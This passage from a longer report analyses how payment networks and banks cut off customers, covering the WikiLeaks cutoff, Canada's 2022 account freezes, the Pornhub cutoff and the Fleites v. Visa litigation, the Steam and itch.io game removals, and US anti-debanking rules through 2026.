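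They called *Backpage* "a closer call" but distinguished it because Dart had blocked purchases of the ads themselves. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case again on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2026). It gave no explanation, and no justice noted a dissent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*.

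Officials who now do what Vullo allegedly did will find it harder to claim that the law was unclear. But an official who uses a slightly different method may still escape damages, because qualified immunity depends on how closely the facts match earlier cases. The immunity doesn't prevent a court from ordering an official to stop, so a business may gain more from quickly seeking an injunction, as Backpage did, than from years of suing for damages.

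### The WikiLeaks cutoff under the four factors

No US court has ruled on the pressure behind the 2010 WikiLeaks cutoff. The table analyzes that pressure under the four factors, using the publicly known facts.

| Factor | Moneybookers, August | Visa and Mastercard, December |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Pentagon officials threatened reprisals, but against WikiLeaks and Assange | Lawmakers' staff pressed the companies directly, in words a court would need to see |
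| Authority | The Pentagon did not regulate a British payment processor | A Senate committee chairman could hold hearings and promote laws, but not fine or prosecute |
| Perceived threat | It closed the account within a week and cited a US watchlist | They gave Forbes no reason |
| Adverse consequences | No known threat to the processor | No known explicit threat |

Senator Lieberman's lack of regulatory power would not by itself have defeated a claim by WikiLeaks, since Dart had no such power over the card networks either. But the evidence against Dart included his written demands and his staff's later boast that he had compelled the companies to act. WikiLeaks might have had enough evidence to begin a lawsuit, but winning would probably have required internal emails like those in which Visa's employees discussed blackmail.

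WikiLeaks would also have had to connect the payments to speech. Donations to a publisher fall between Backpage's ad sales, which directly paid for publication, and the NRA's insurance. They fund a publisher's work as a whole, so blocking them makes all of that work harder without stopping any particular document. Foreign organisations operating abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, so American donors might have had a better case than WikiLeaks.

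### When no official is involved

The First Amendment restrains the government, so it doesn't protect a business from a payment company that acts without government pressure. Posner said Dart would have been within his rights if he had campaigned against Backpage purely as a private citizen. Backpage had no First Amendment claim over American Express's withdrawal, because no official had asked for it. A campaign group can ask Mastercard to drop a lawful publisher, and Mastercard can agree, without violating the First Amendment.

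Private and official motives are also hard to separate. In an internal message on 2 July 2015, someone at Mastercard suggested that the company "hide behind" the referral from law enforcement, partly to avoid embarrassment if Backpage found another bank. A payment company can blame an official for a decision it wanted to make anyway, or claim to have acted independently after giving in to a threat, as Posner suspected Visa had done. A customer usually can't tell which happened without suing and getting the internal emails.

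The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that payment companies are badly placed to make these decisions because their commercial interests don't match the public's interest in diverse speech. This is a fair criticism of their incentives, but it doesn't give a refused customer a legal claim. For that, the customer needs a contract, as DataCell had in Iceland, or a law that requires payment companies to serve it.

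### Canada's frozen accounts

Governments can also stop payments openly. In early 2022, truck drivers and other protesters against Canada's COVID-19 rules occupied central Ottawa for weeks, while others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, the first use of the law since Parliament passed it in 1988. The next day it issued the Emergency Economic Measures Order.

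The order told banks, credit unions, payment services and other financial firms to stop dealing with anyone directly or indirectly taking part in the banned protests. Firms had to freeze these people's accounts without waiting for a court order and report the accounts to the police or the intelligence service, and nobody could sue a firm for complying with the order. The police gave banks names, but the order contained no list, so each firm had to keep checking whether its customers were covered.

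The firms froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. Some were joint accounts, so spouses who had not protested could also lose access to their money. The government revoked the emergency on 23 February, and most accounts reopened around then.

A public inquiry, which the Emergencies Act requires after every emergency, concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal test for declaring one. Its commissioner, Paul Rouleau, reached this conclusion reluctantly and criticised the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen. In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed that the test had been met, holding that the declaration was unreasonable and exceeded the government's powers. He also held that the economic order had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, partly because it set no objective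 standard for firms to apply before they acted. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026.

The protesters therefore got a clearer judgment than WikiLeaks ever got on the American pressure. But the freeze had served its purpose almost two years before the first ruling. Immunity also removed banks' main reason to hesitate over a doubtful name, because they could be penalised for missing a protester but not sued for freezing the wrong person's account while following the order.

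### Sanctions, and companies that go further

Sanctions are orders that forbid companies to deal with listed people, firms or governments. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western sanctions required Visa and Mastercard to block several Russian banks. On 5 March both companies suspended all operations in Russia, though the sanctions in force did not require it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had asked for such a step. Visa and Mastercard cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad, and those issued elsewhere stopped working in Russia.

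People inside Russia could still use their existing Visa and Mastercard cards, because by 2022 a national system could process domestic card payments without the two networks. Russia had built that system in response to Visa and Mastercard cutting off some Russian banks in 2014, when the US imposed sanctions over Crimea. A card network is a chokepoint only while its users can't replace it, and the smaller cutoff in 2014 had given Russia eight years to prepare.

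A person under sanctions can't build a national payment system. In February 2025 President Donald Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities, because it had investigated Americans and Israelis. By the end of the year his administration had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors, including Nicolas Guillou, a French judge who had helped authorise an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

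The sanctions bar American companies from serving the people listed. Guillou told Le Monde that he had lost accounts with firms such as Amazon and PayPal, and that Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France. He could no longer use cards on the American networks, even in Europe, and said that some non-American banks had also closed accounts. A European bank that needs dollars or American partners has good reason to avoid a sanctioned customer even where US law does not directly bind it, much the same calculation made by the banks that dropped payday lenders.

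### What a written order adds

People harmed by a written government order can read it, see who issued it and usually challenge it in court. The Canadian protesters could quote the rule that had frozen their money and ask a judge whether the government had the power to make it, while WikiLeaks could only guess what lawmakers' staff had told Visa. It was also clear when the Canadian order ended, whereas Visa and Mastercard could keep refusing Backpage after a court had stopped the sheriff from pressuring them.

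A court may be open only to some of the people affected. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked the government from enforcing US sanctions on the International Criminal Court against two American human rights advocates who wanted to keep working with the court's prosecutor. The judge found that the sanctions probably violated their freedom of speech. The ruling did not unblock Guillou's cards. A listed person can ask the US Treasury to remove the listing or challenge it in an American court, but US judges usually defer heavily to the president on foreign policy.

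A formal order also doesn't ensure that the government has a good reason for it, or that companies will do only what it requires. The sanctions on the judges were published and named their targets, but they punished the judges for their rulings. Visa and Mastercard went beyond their legal duties in Russia, and some banks apparently did so with Guillou. Customers who object to these extra restrictions must again take up the dispute with a private company.

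## Pornhub and other sellers of adult content, 2020–2026

Visa and Mastercard stopped card payments on Pornhub in December 2020 under pressure from a newspaper column. No law or court order required them to, and no official is known to have demanded it. Pornhub, then owned by the Montreal company MindGeek, let anyone upload videos, and some showed the sexual abuse of children or of adults who had not consented. Within days of the cutoff, the company removed most of the site's videos, which years of complaints had not made it do.

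### Six days in December

On 4 December 2020 the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof published "The Children of Pornhub", about young people, including Serena Fleites, whose abuse had appeared on the site. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Visa's Motion to Dismiss* (2022) summarises the account she later gave in a lawsuit. When she was 13, her boyfriend pressured her into making an explicit video and uploaded it without her consent. It had 400,000 views by the time she found it. Pretending to be her mother, she told the company that the video was child pornography, and the company took a few weeks to remove it. By then users had made copies, one of which reached 2.7 million views. When she reported the copies, the company asked her for photographs to prove that she was the child in them.

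Kristof reported that Pornhub added 1.36 million hours of video in a year, and that MindGeek had about 80 moderators. Watching all of that video at normal speed would take 680 people, each working 2,000 hours a year. Fleites's lawyers said the company had no more than about 30 moderators and paid them bonuses based on how many videos they approved.

Kristof asked why card companies should support such a business. PayPal had stopped processing payments for Pornhub in November 2019. Campaigners had also sent Visa letters and emails describing the abuse, and Visa had answered that neutrality under the law was "vital for the free flow of commerce". After Kristof's column, Visa and Mastercard announced reviews almost at once. Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager who had read the column, later said he had texted Mastercard's chief executive about it and quickly received a reply that the company was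 working on it.

Pornhub tried to avoid a cutoff on 8 December by limiting uploads to verified users and stopping most downloads, which had allowed people to save a video and repost it after its removal. Two days later Mastercard announced that its investigation had confirmed unlawful content on the site, and that it had told the banks connecting Pornhub to its network to stop processing its cards there. Visa told its banks to suspend payments while it investigated.

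On 14 December Pornhub took down all videos from unverified uploaders. According to Fleites's complaint, this removed more than 10 million videos, over 80% of the company's content.

### What cards could still pay for

Most visitors to Pornhub never used a card there. Customers used cards to buy premium subscriptions, clips from performers, and advertising, which MindGeek sold through its subsidiary TrafficJunky. Fleites alleged that TrafficJunky brought in more than half of MindGeek's revenue. MindGeek also owned subscription sites that showed only professionally made films.

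| | Pornhub | Sister sites with professional films | Advertising through TrafficJunky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Suspended in December 2020 and not restored | Suspended, then restored | Restored after the first suspension, according to Fleites; suspended in August 2022 |
| Mastercard | Ended in December 2020 | Not covered by the Pornhub announcement | Suspended in August 2022 |

For more than a year and a half, customers could not use Visa cards to subscribe to Pornhub, but companies could still use them to advertise there. The restriction hurt performers who sold subscriptions and clips, while MindGeek kept its advertising revenue, allegedly its largest source of income.

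Visa had a case for allowing payments to the company's professional sites. They used adult actors under contract, which made abuse much less likely, and cutting off the whole company would have punished customers and performers on sites that nobody had accused. But the adverts ran beside the user-uploaded videos that had caused the scandal. If Visa meant to stop making money from those videos, it is hard to see why it would block subscriptions but still allow payments for adverts.

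The networks had better grounds for acting against Pornhub than against WikiLeaks. Child abuse videos are illegal practically everywhere, and both networks' rules already prohibited illegal sales. Their procedure was harder to defend. Mastercard said it had confirmed violations but did not publish how many videos it had examined or what share of them broke the law. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether a narrower remedy would have been enough, and lawful performers on the site had no way to argue for one.

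### Mastercard's rules of 2021

In April 2021 Mastercard announced standards for every site that sells adult content, effective from 15 October. US law already required producers of pornography to keep records of performers' ages. Mastercard went further by making the sites that host other people's videos responsible for checking them. Under its standards a site must:

- verify the age and identity of everyone who uploads content, and have documents showing that everyone depicted is an adult who consented to being filmed and to publication;
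- review content before publishing it, and monitor live streams as they happen;
- resolve complaints about illegal or nonconsensual content within seven business days;
- let anyone depicted ask for removal, with a neutral body deciding disputes about consent at the site's expense;
- avoid search terms and marketing that suggest child abuse or lack of consent.

Mastercard has no contract with the sites, so it imposes these duties on acquiring banks. Suppose a woman sells videos through a small clip site. Mastercard requires the site's acquiring bank to register the site and certify that the controls exist. The bank writes the same duties into its contract with the site or with the payment processor in between. The site then asks the woman for identity documents for herself and everyone who appears with her, including people in videos she made years ago. Each month the site reports to the bank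 on flagged content and what it did about it. If the woman can't find a former partner to sign a form, the site has to take the video down, even if the partner consented at the time.

Reviewing videos costs money too. If a hypothetical site receives 2,000 clips a week and each takes six minutes to check, it needs 200 hours of work a week, or five full-time reviewers. A large platform can spread such costs over many more sales, so the rule probably favours companies about as large as those that caused the problem.

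Even so, the rules are better than the December cutoff. Mastercard published them six months in advance, they apply to all sellers, and a site can learn what it has to do to keep its account. They also give people in the videos a neutral arbiter, which Mastercard doesn't offer to merchants on its list of terminated accounts. But in 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the policy, arguing that it was unfair and harmed lawful sex workers.

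A company can comply with card-network rules and still lose access to banks. In August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site on which many performers sell explicit material, announced that it would ban such material from October. Its founder, Tim Stokely, told the Financial Times that Mastercard's new standards had not prompted the decision, because OnlyFans already met them. He blamed banks, including BNY Mellon, which he said had been rejecting transfers connected with the company. OnlyFans dropped the plan within a week, after performers protested and its banks gave assurances. The ban had threatened a large amount of income. OnlyFans creators received about $3.9 billion in the year to November 2021, although not all of them sell pornography.

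### Suing the network that kept paying

Fleites sued MindGeek and Visa in June 2021. US law allows trafficking victims to sue anyone who knowingly benefits, or conspires to benefit, from taking part in a sex trafficking venture. MindGeek had profited from her videos by placing adverts beside them. Her claim against Visa depended on the harder question of whether a payment network joins in the wrongdoing if it knows what a merchant is doing and continues to process the merchant's payments.

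On 29 July 2022 Judge Cormac Carney refused to dismiss Visa from the case. He had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true, because Visa had not yet presented evidence. He rejected her claim that Visa had taken part in the trafficking venture, since Visa had never dealt with her, her videos or the men who exploited her. But he allowed her claim that Visa had conspired with MindGeek. He reasoned that a court could infer an agreement to profit from child abuse videos if Visa knew that MindGeek was making money from them and still recognised it as a merchant.

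Visa argued that Fleites's injuries came from other people's decisions, and that she had merely assumed Visa could force MindGeek to operate differently. Carney answered that after Visa suspended MindGeek in December 2020, MindGeek removed 80% of its videos. He compared Visa to someone who controls the valve but blames the person holding the hose for the spill. Visa also said that banks stand between it and merchants. Carney noted that Visa had submitted no evidence of this, and that Fleites alleged Visa had the final decision.

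Visa also relied on its 2007 victory over Perfect 10, but Carney distinguished that case because copyright infringement doesn't require a payment. The trafficking law, by contrast, makes profiting from the abuse a separate crime, and the profit arrives through payments. The distinction is convincing, but it could apply to any of the many crimes that consist of making money from something.

Visa warned that the theory would upend the payment industry. Carney replied that he was not asking Visa to police billions of transactions. The claim concerned an "immense, well known, and highly visible business" that Visa allegedly knew was making money from child abuse videos. This might not reassure a bank, because a newspaper can make almost any business well known.

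Six days after the ruling, Visa's chief executive responded in *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* (Kelly, 2022). He disputed the decision but suspended TrafficJunky because of the "new uncertainty" it had created, so Visa cards could no longer buy advertising on any MindGeek site. Mastercard also suspended TrafficJunky, saying that the ruling had alerted it to advertising revenue that indirectly funded Pornhub. No court or legislature had ordered the suspensions. Carney's decision had only allowed a lawsuit to continue, but the prospect of damages was enough to end payments that the networks had continued to allow after their own reviews.

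Kelly also wrote, accurately, that banks have the direct relationships with merchants and must attest to their compliance. But when the public demanded action in 2020, both networks told the banks what to do, as Visa had done with Backpage. A network can therefore end a merchant's payments by instructing its banks, whoever signed the merchant's contract.

### Why a judge dismissed the case and then revived it

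Judge Wesley Hsu took over the case and, on 26 September 2025, dismissed all the claims against Visa that were then before him. The law firm Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025) explains his reasoning. A conspirator must know of the illegal aim, agree to pursue it and intend to further it. Hsu accepted that Fleites had plausibly alleged knowledge, since campaigners had written to Visa and PayPal had publicly left. But he thought she had described only a passive commercial relationship. She had not alleged that Visa tailored its services to abusive content or coordinated with MindGeek. He relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court refused in 2023 to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because terrorists used their ordinary services.

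Carney was willing to infer an agreement between Visa and MindGeek from what Visa knew and its continued processing of MindGeek's payments, but Hsu wanted evidence that Visa had done something for MindGeek beyond its usual business.

In a new complaint, Fleites's lawyers alleged that Visa had agreed with MindGeek to make illegal conduct on its sites less visible, which would mean that Visa helped the company look cleaner while the videos stayed up. According to Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*, they also alleged that Visa and its banks had sometimes suggested changing words and descriptions connected with illegal content, and had lifted payment restrictions despite clear signs of trafficking.

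On 9 July 2026 Hsu allowed the federal trafficking conspiracy claim to proceed. Taking the allegation as true, he wrote that Visa had "provided business advice to that merchant on how it might avoid regulatory scrutiny". According to the passage quoted in *Court*, McGrady's (2026) report for the adult industry magazine AVN, the alleged agreement to minimise visibility now "sufficiently demonstrates conspiracy". *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026), in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, also mentions strengthened allegations that Visa gave MindGeek preferential treatment.

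Hsu also kept a claim under California's unfair competition law. He dismissed a civil conspiracy claim and did not let the plaintiffs try it again, according to Payments Dive, a trade news site. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told the site that Visa had excused MindGeek from its standards because of MindGeek's transaction volume. Visa, which also faces 14 related cases, declined to comment.

Eleven days later Hsu dismissed a group of lenders led by Colbeck Capital, which had financed MindGeek in 2011 and 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) lists allegations that look at least as serious as those against Visa. The lenders had allegedly investigated the company before lending, charged more than 20% interest on a fully secured loan, and advised on acquisitions. But general involvement in a bad business was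 not enough without a specific link to the abuse, and the plaintiffs had not identified a single report or message that would have told Colbeck about the alleged conspiracy. Their claim that Colbeck controlled MindGeek also contradicted their earlier account that its three owners controlled it.

Hsu's test is fairer to payment companies than Carney's, because providing an ordinary service to millions of merchants reveals little about what the provider wants. But if a network advises a troubled merchant on cleaning up its site, a plaintiff could later call the emails evidence of a conspiracy. A court can probably distinguish telling a site to remove illegal videos from telling it to remove the words that make them easy to spot, but a cautious company lawyer might still prefer to close the account, which creates no such evidence.

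On 22 July Hsu refused Visa's request to penalise the plaintiffs' lawyers for making allegedly baseless claims. Visa and the plaintiffs asked him to give Visa until 8 September to answer the complaint. Clough (2026) reported in *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal* that on 6 November, in another part of the Pornhub litigation, a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval to a $120 million settlement between the companies behind Pornhub and abuse survivors in California and Alabama. The settlement doesn't establish what Visa knew or agreed to, and the allegations against Visa remain unproven.

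### What victims gained

The main argument for the cutoff is that it worked where complaints had not. Fleites had spent years reporting copies of her videos one at a time. Some later videos of her as a minor were still on Pornhub in June 2020. When the site removed all unverified uploads, a victim no longer had to find each copy and prove her age to the company earning money from it.

Governments acted much more slowly. In December 2023, three years after the cutoff, the company (now called Aylo) reached an agreement with federal prosecutors in New York over money it had received from a trafficking operation, and accepted an independent monitor. In 2025 it agreed to pay $5 million to settle claims by the Federal Trade Commission and the state of Utah about abusive content. If the networks had waited for the authorities, the old upload policy would have lasted several more years unless other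 pressure had changed it.

The amount of abuse the removal stopped is harder to measure. Carney inferred that much of the deleted content was actual or suspected child abuse material, but Pornhub selected videos by whether it had verified the uploader, so it would have deleted lawful videos along with recordings of crimes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child abuse material, had confirmed 118 cases on Pornhub between 2017 and 2019. The true number is certainly higher, since the charity counts only what it finds and confirms. MindGeek made more than 13,000 reports to the US clearing house for such material in 2020, some of them duplicates. Even so, it seems likely that most of the 10 million videos were lawful and that victims benefited from the removal of only a relatively small number.

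The remedy also left a gap, because verifying an uploader doesn't establish that the other people in the video agreed to its publication. Canada's privacy commissioner investigated a complaint from a woman whose former boyfriend had posted an intimate video of her, and concluded in 2024 that the company had still not been getting consent directly from everyone depicted. Mastercard's 2021 standards addressed this problem, but Pornhub could no longer take Mastercard payments from subscribers, so it had less to lose by not meeting them. A network loses some of its influence over a merchant by cutting it off, particularly if the network doesn't say how the merchant could return.

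### What performers lost

Lawful performers lost card sales on Pornhub all at once, whether or not the site had verified them. When PayPal left in 2019, Pornhub said the decision affected more than 100,000 performers who received payouts through it. That figure comes from a company that wanted PayPal back, and it covers people who had to change how they were paid, many of whom presumably did not lose all their income.

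In a 2023 survey of performers and others in the adult industry by the Free Speech Coalition, its trade association, 63% said they had lost a bank account or other financial service because of their work, and nearly 40% said this had happened in the past year. People who had lost an account were probably more likely to answer, so the true rates could be lower. The survey covered closures by all kinds of financial companies over many years, so it can't isolate the effect of the Pornhub cutoff or Mastercard's rules. It does suggest that losing an account is common in this lawful trade.

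The evidence on income is even weaker. Performers who lost subscribers on Pornhub might have moved those subscribers to OnlyFans, and the pandemic was increasing demand for online pornography at the same time. A fair estimate would require tracking the same performers' earnings across several sites before and after December 2020. Without one, the claim that the cutoff impoverished sex workers is plausible for those who depended on Pornhub but unproven for performers in general.

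The EFF objected to the cutoff on principle at the time, while accepting that sexual exploitation needs a serious response. It pointed out that some of Pornhub's strongest critics were sex workers, whose own sites struggled to keep card payments. By refusing those smaller sites, payment companies had protected Pornhub from competitors that might have treated performers better. The EFF also argued that nobody had given card companies the authority to decide on online speech, and that their decisions often affect people with less power than MindGeek.

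The lawsuit against Visa makes this imbalance worse. A victim can sue a network for serving an abusive site too long, but a performer who loses her income to an excessive cutoff usually has no claim against the network. Riverfront Times expects small, independent creators to suffer most if processors react to the Fleites case by avoiding adult content altogether. The networks would be acting rationally, as banks did when they dropped all payday lenders during Operation Choke Point.

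### Games on Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 a dispute over payments for pornography extended to video games in which no real people appeared. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, had objected to games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. Its members had helped get one, *No Mercy*, withdrawn from sale in April. On 11 July the group published an open letter asking the heads of PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and other payment companies to stop processing payments for platforms that sold such games.

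Within a week Valve, which owns Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, had added a rule against content that might violate the standards of its payment processors or their networks and banks. It removed hundreds of games, many with incest themes. On 24 July itch.io, a smaller marketplace popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search without warning. It had no time to find out which ones the payment companies would accept, so it hid lawful games with no connection to the campaign, including some about their authors' own experiences of abuse.

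The companies involved gave different accounts of who had demanded what.

| Company or group | Its account |
|---|---|
| Collective Shout | It wrote to payment companies because Steam had ignored its complaints for months |
| Valve | Payment processors objected to the games and cited a Mastercard rule about damage to its brand; Mastercard would not speak to Valve directly |
| Mastercard | It had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game platforms, and it allows all lawful purchases |
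| Visa | It processes legal transactions and does not moderate what merchants sell |
| itch.io | Its payment processors were scrutinising its adult content after the campaign |
| Stripe, as reported by itch.io | Its banking partners did not allow it to support sexually explicit content |

Mastercard and Valve could both be telling the truth. Processors and banks, worried about fines, could have applied Mastercard's rule without Mastercard looking at any games. Valve said it told the processors that it sold only games that were legal to distribute, and that they rejected this answer. The processors' position matches the text of the rule, which gives sexual images lacking serious artistic value as an example of what may damage the brand, but it doesn't fit well with Mastercard's public assurance about lawful purchases.

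This arrangement makes it almost impossible for a developer to find anyone responsible. She has a contract with Valve, but Valve blames the processors, the processors cite Mastercard, and Mastercard says it required nothing. Pornhub at least knew which companies had cut it off and broadly why. The game developers lost their sales to a rule that no company admitted applying to them, and none offered to decide whether a particular game broke it.

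Valve had a strong reason to give in, because it said that losing payment methods would prevent customers from buying other products on Steam. In early July, one of PayPal's banks had already stopped processing Steam payments in many of the smaller currencies, which Valve linked to the same dispute over content. A few hundred niche games were worth very little to Valve compared with the risk of losing more payment methods.

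The risk of abuse is therefore higher here than in Pornhub's case. Collective Shout was entitled to campaign, and many people would share its disgust at the games. But it needed only an open letter and, by its own account, about a thousand supporters writing to payment companies. It didn't have to show that any game was illegal. A group that dislikes gay romance novels or games about abortion could use the same method. In 2012, PayPal had already told the e-book distributor Smashwords to remove fiction about rape, incest and bestiality, though it largely backed down after authors protested.

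Players and developers responded in July 2025 by calling Visa and Mastercard in large numbers to complain. On 31 July, itch.io began restoring free adult games to its search results, since nobody needed a card to download them. It kept the paid ones hidden while it looked for a processor willing to handle them. Mastercard issued its statement on 1 August, but Valve kept its new rule.

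## US and British limits on cutting off lawful customers, 2025–2026

When itch.io hid its adult games in July 2025, no federal law generally required American payment companies to serve lawful sellers. On 7 August, President Trump signed an executive order against debanking, which means closing or refusing accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful but disliked business.

Payday lenders had made the same complaint long before the order, during Operation Choke Point. Conservatives took it up after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, when several financial companies dropped customers linked to Trump. JPMorgan Chase closed Trump's accounts that year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, finalised a rule on fair access to large banks six days before Trump's first term ended, then shelved it two weeks later under President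 Joe Biden. Florida and other states passed their own fair-access laws. Cryptocurrency companies said that bank supervisors were treating them as they had treated payday lenders.

### The pause letters on crypto

In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC wrote to about two dozen banks, asking them to pause or not expand their existing or planned digital-currency services, such as letting customers buy bitcoin through the bank's app. In October 2023 the FDIC's inspector general criticised the agency for setting no deadline for its own review.

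The letters became public because Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, backed a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDIC released heavily redacted copies in December 2024 and fuller ones a month later, after a judge objected. In February 2025 its new acting chairman, Travis Hill, published 175 documents about crypto supervision. Hill had already criticised the agency's approach and had an interest in showing that it was wrong.

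The documents are good evidence that supervisors stopped lawful projects by letter, without a rule or a formal order, and sometimes kept banks waiting for months. They are much weaker evidence about closed accounts, because the letters dealt with products that banks wanted to offer and contained no instruction to drop crypto companies as customers. In January 2023 the federal banking agencies had said that they neither prohibited nor discouraged banks from serving any type of customer. A banker who had received a pause letter might not have believed this, but the letters can't show how many accounts closed as a result.

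Supervisors also had a financial reason for caution. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, crypto customers withdrew about $8 billion from Silvergate Bank in one quarter. Those withdrawals are a good reason to limit a bank's reliance on crypto deposits, but a poor reason for an open-ended pause at a bank whose customers only wanted to buy bitcoin.

The OCC (2025) has since published banks' formal requests and its answers. It also said it was investigating whether the largest banks had themselves debanked crypto customers.

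### The executive order of August 2025

Executive Order 14331, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", instructs federal agencies and works through their existing powers over financial institutions. Kaplinsky (2026), in *FTC Sends Debanking Letters To PayPal, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard*, describes it as prohibiting institutions of any size from denying service over politics, religion or lawful business. A customer who loses her account can't sue her bank under the order.

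According to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank "Debanking Activities"* (2026), the order defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting a customer's access to financial services, or worsening the terms, because of the customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of a lawful business that the provider "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". A bank that drops a pornography site because too many customers dispute their charges would fall outside this definition. If the bank drops the site because its managers think pornography is immoral, the definition would apply only if a regulator considers moral disapproval political.

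The order told the agencies to:

- remove reputation risk from their guidance and examination manuals;
- look for banks with past or current debanking policies, within 120 days, and take remedial action such as fines;
- refer unresolved cases of religious discrimination to the attorney general;
- have lenders in the Small Business Administration's loan programmes find customers they had wrongly refused, including those refused payment processing, and offer to serve them.

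In September 2025 the OCC gave banks a stronger reason to comply. It announced that it would consider a bank's record on debanking when deciding on licences and grading how well the bank serves its local communities (Phillips, 2026, *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters To Payment Industry*).

### The end of reputation risk in bank supervision

Some regulators had begun dropping reputation risk before the order. The OCC started deleting it from its handbooks in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve removed it from its examinations in June. On 7 April 2026 the FDIC's board unanimously approved a final rule on reputation risk, issued jointly with the OCC. Future officials can repeal the rule only through another public rulemaking, but they could have restored the deleted handbook pages without one.

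The rule prohibits the two agencies from criticising or penalising a bank over reputation risk, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). Examiners also may not require or encourage a bank to drop customers over their political, social, cultural or religious views, their constitutionally protected speech, or their involvement in a lawful but politically disfavoured business. Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026) adds that an anti-evasion clause stops examiners from raising the same concern under another name, such as compliance. The Federal Reserve proposed a parallel rule in February 2026.

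Examiners can still criticise a bank for bad loans, a shortage of cash, weak controls against fraud or money laundering, and breaches of the law. In 2013, an FDIC supervisor pressed a Chicago-area bank to drop a payday lender. Under the new rule, he could have asked why so many of the lender's debits came back unpaid and demanded better controls if he found them weak, but he could not have told the bank to end the relationship because of the lender's "F" grade from the Better Business Bureau.

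Public Citizen's *Comment on Proposed Rule* opposes the change, arguing that examiners should be free to consider every risk to a bank. The consumer group is right that a bank with a terrible reputation can lose its depositors. But an examiner who fears a run can check the bank's cash and deposits directly, without predicting what the public will think of one customer. In a statement published by the OCC (2026), Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould defended the rule as a way to reduce opportunities for regulatory abuse.

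The rule restrains only the regulators, so a bank can still refuse a customer to protect its own reputation, and Mastercard can still enforce its rule against sales that damage its brand.

### The FTC's letters to the payment companies

Bank supervisors have little direct authority over the companies that cut off WikiLeaks and Pornhub, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more. On 26 March 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned the chief executives of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard by letter that debanking might violate the FTC Act.

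Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. As the FTC (2026) explained in its letter to Visa, a statement is deceptive if it is material and would probably mislead consumers acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Ferguson's theory is strongest where a company has made a promise. Stripe tells customers that it "does not discriminate based on political affiliation or viewpoints". If it closed a campaign group's account because of the group's opinions, the FTC could argue that the promise had misled the group into relying on Stripe. That argument is harder against a company that openly reserves wide discretion in its terms, because its customers can't easily claim they were misled. The FTC would then have to show that the cutoff was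 unfair.

Ferguson argued that customers can't avoid the harm, because the companies are dominant and often act in parallel, and that political cutoffs have "no readily apparent" benefits. The claim about dominance fits the card networks well, as DataCell discovered when it looked for another way to take Visa and Mastercard payments. The claim about benefits is easier to dispute, since a processor might say that dropping an organisation that harasses people protects its other customers.

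In his letters to the networks, Ferguson went further and told Visa not to "countenance unlawful debanking by members that process transactions on its network". Visa and Mastercard have used their power over acquiring banks to get sellers dropped, and Ferguson was suggesting they use it to keep lawful sellers connected. He did not explain how a network should find out why one of thousands of banks had closed an account.

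He also warned the companies against cutting off Americans to satisfy foreign governments. In a footnote to the PayPal letter, the FTC (2026) cited a news report about Canada freezing the trucker protesters' accounts.

The FTC's letters are only warnings, and the agency "didn't cite any specific infractions by the companies", Payments Dive reported. They mainly address political and religious discrimination, so a game developer or pornographic performer would probably have to rely on the broken-promise argument. Kaplinsky notes that no court has tested the FTC's claim that discrimination can be an unfair practice. A federal court rejected a similar claim by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, ruling that Congress must clearly authorise such an important policy.

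Stripe denied restricting service over political views. PayPal declined to comment, and the two networks did not respond.

By early November 2026, the FTC had apparently brought no debanking case against any of the four. PayPal disclosed an FTC investigation, but it concerned marketing, fees and purchase protections, according to Law360's *PayPal's Financial Offerings Are Under Fresh FTC Scrutiny*.

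### What the Comptroller found at nine banks

On 14 October 2026, the OCC published the results of the review required by the executive order. It had examined policies dating from 2020 to September 2025 at the nine largest national banks it supervised, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank and Wells Fargo. Its staff reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints, about 420,000 pages of bank documents and hundreds of individual decisions, according to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices*.

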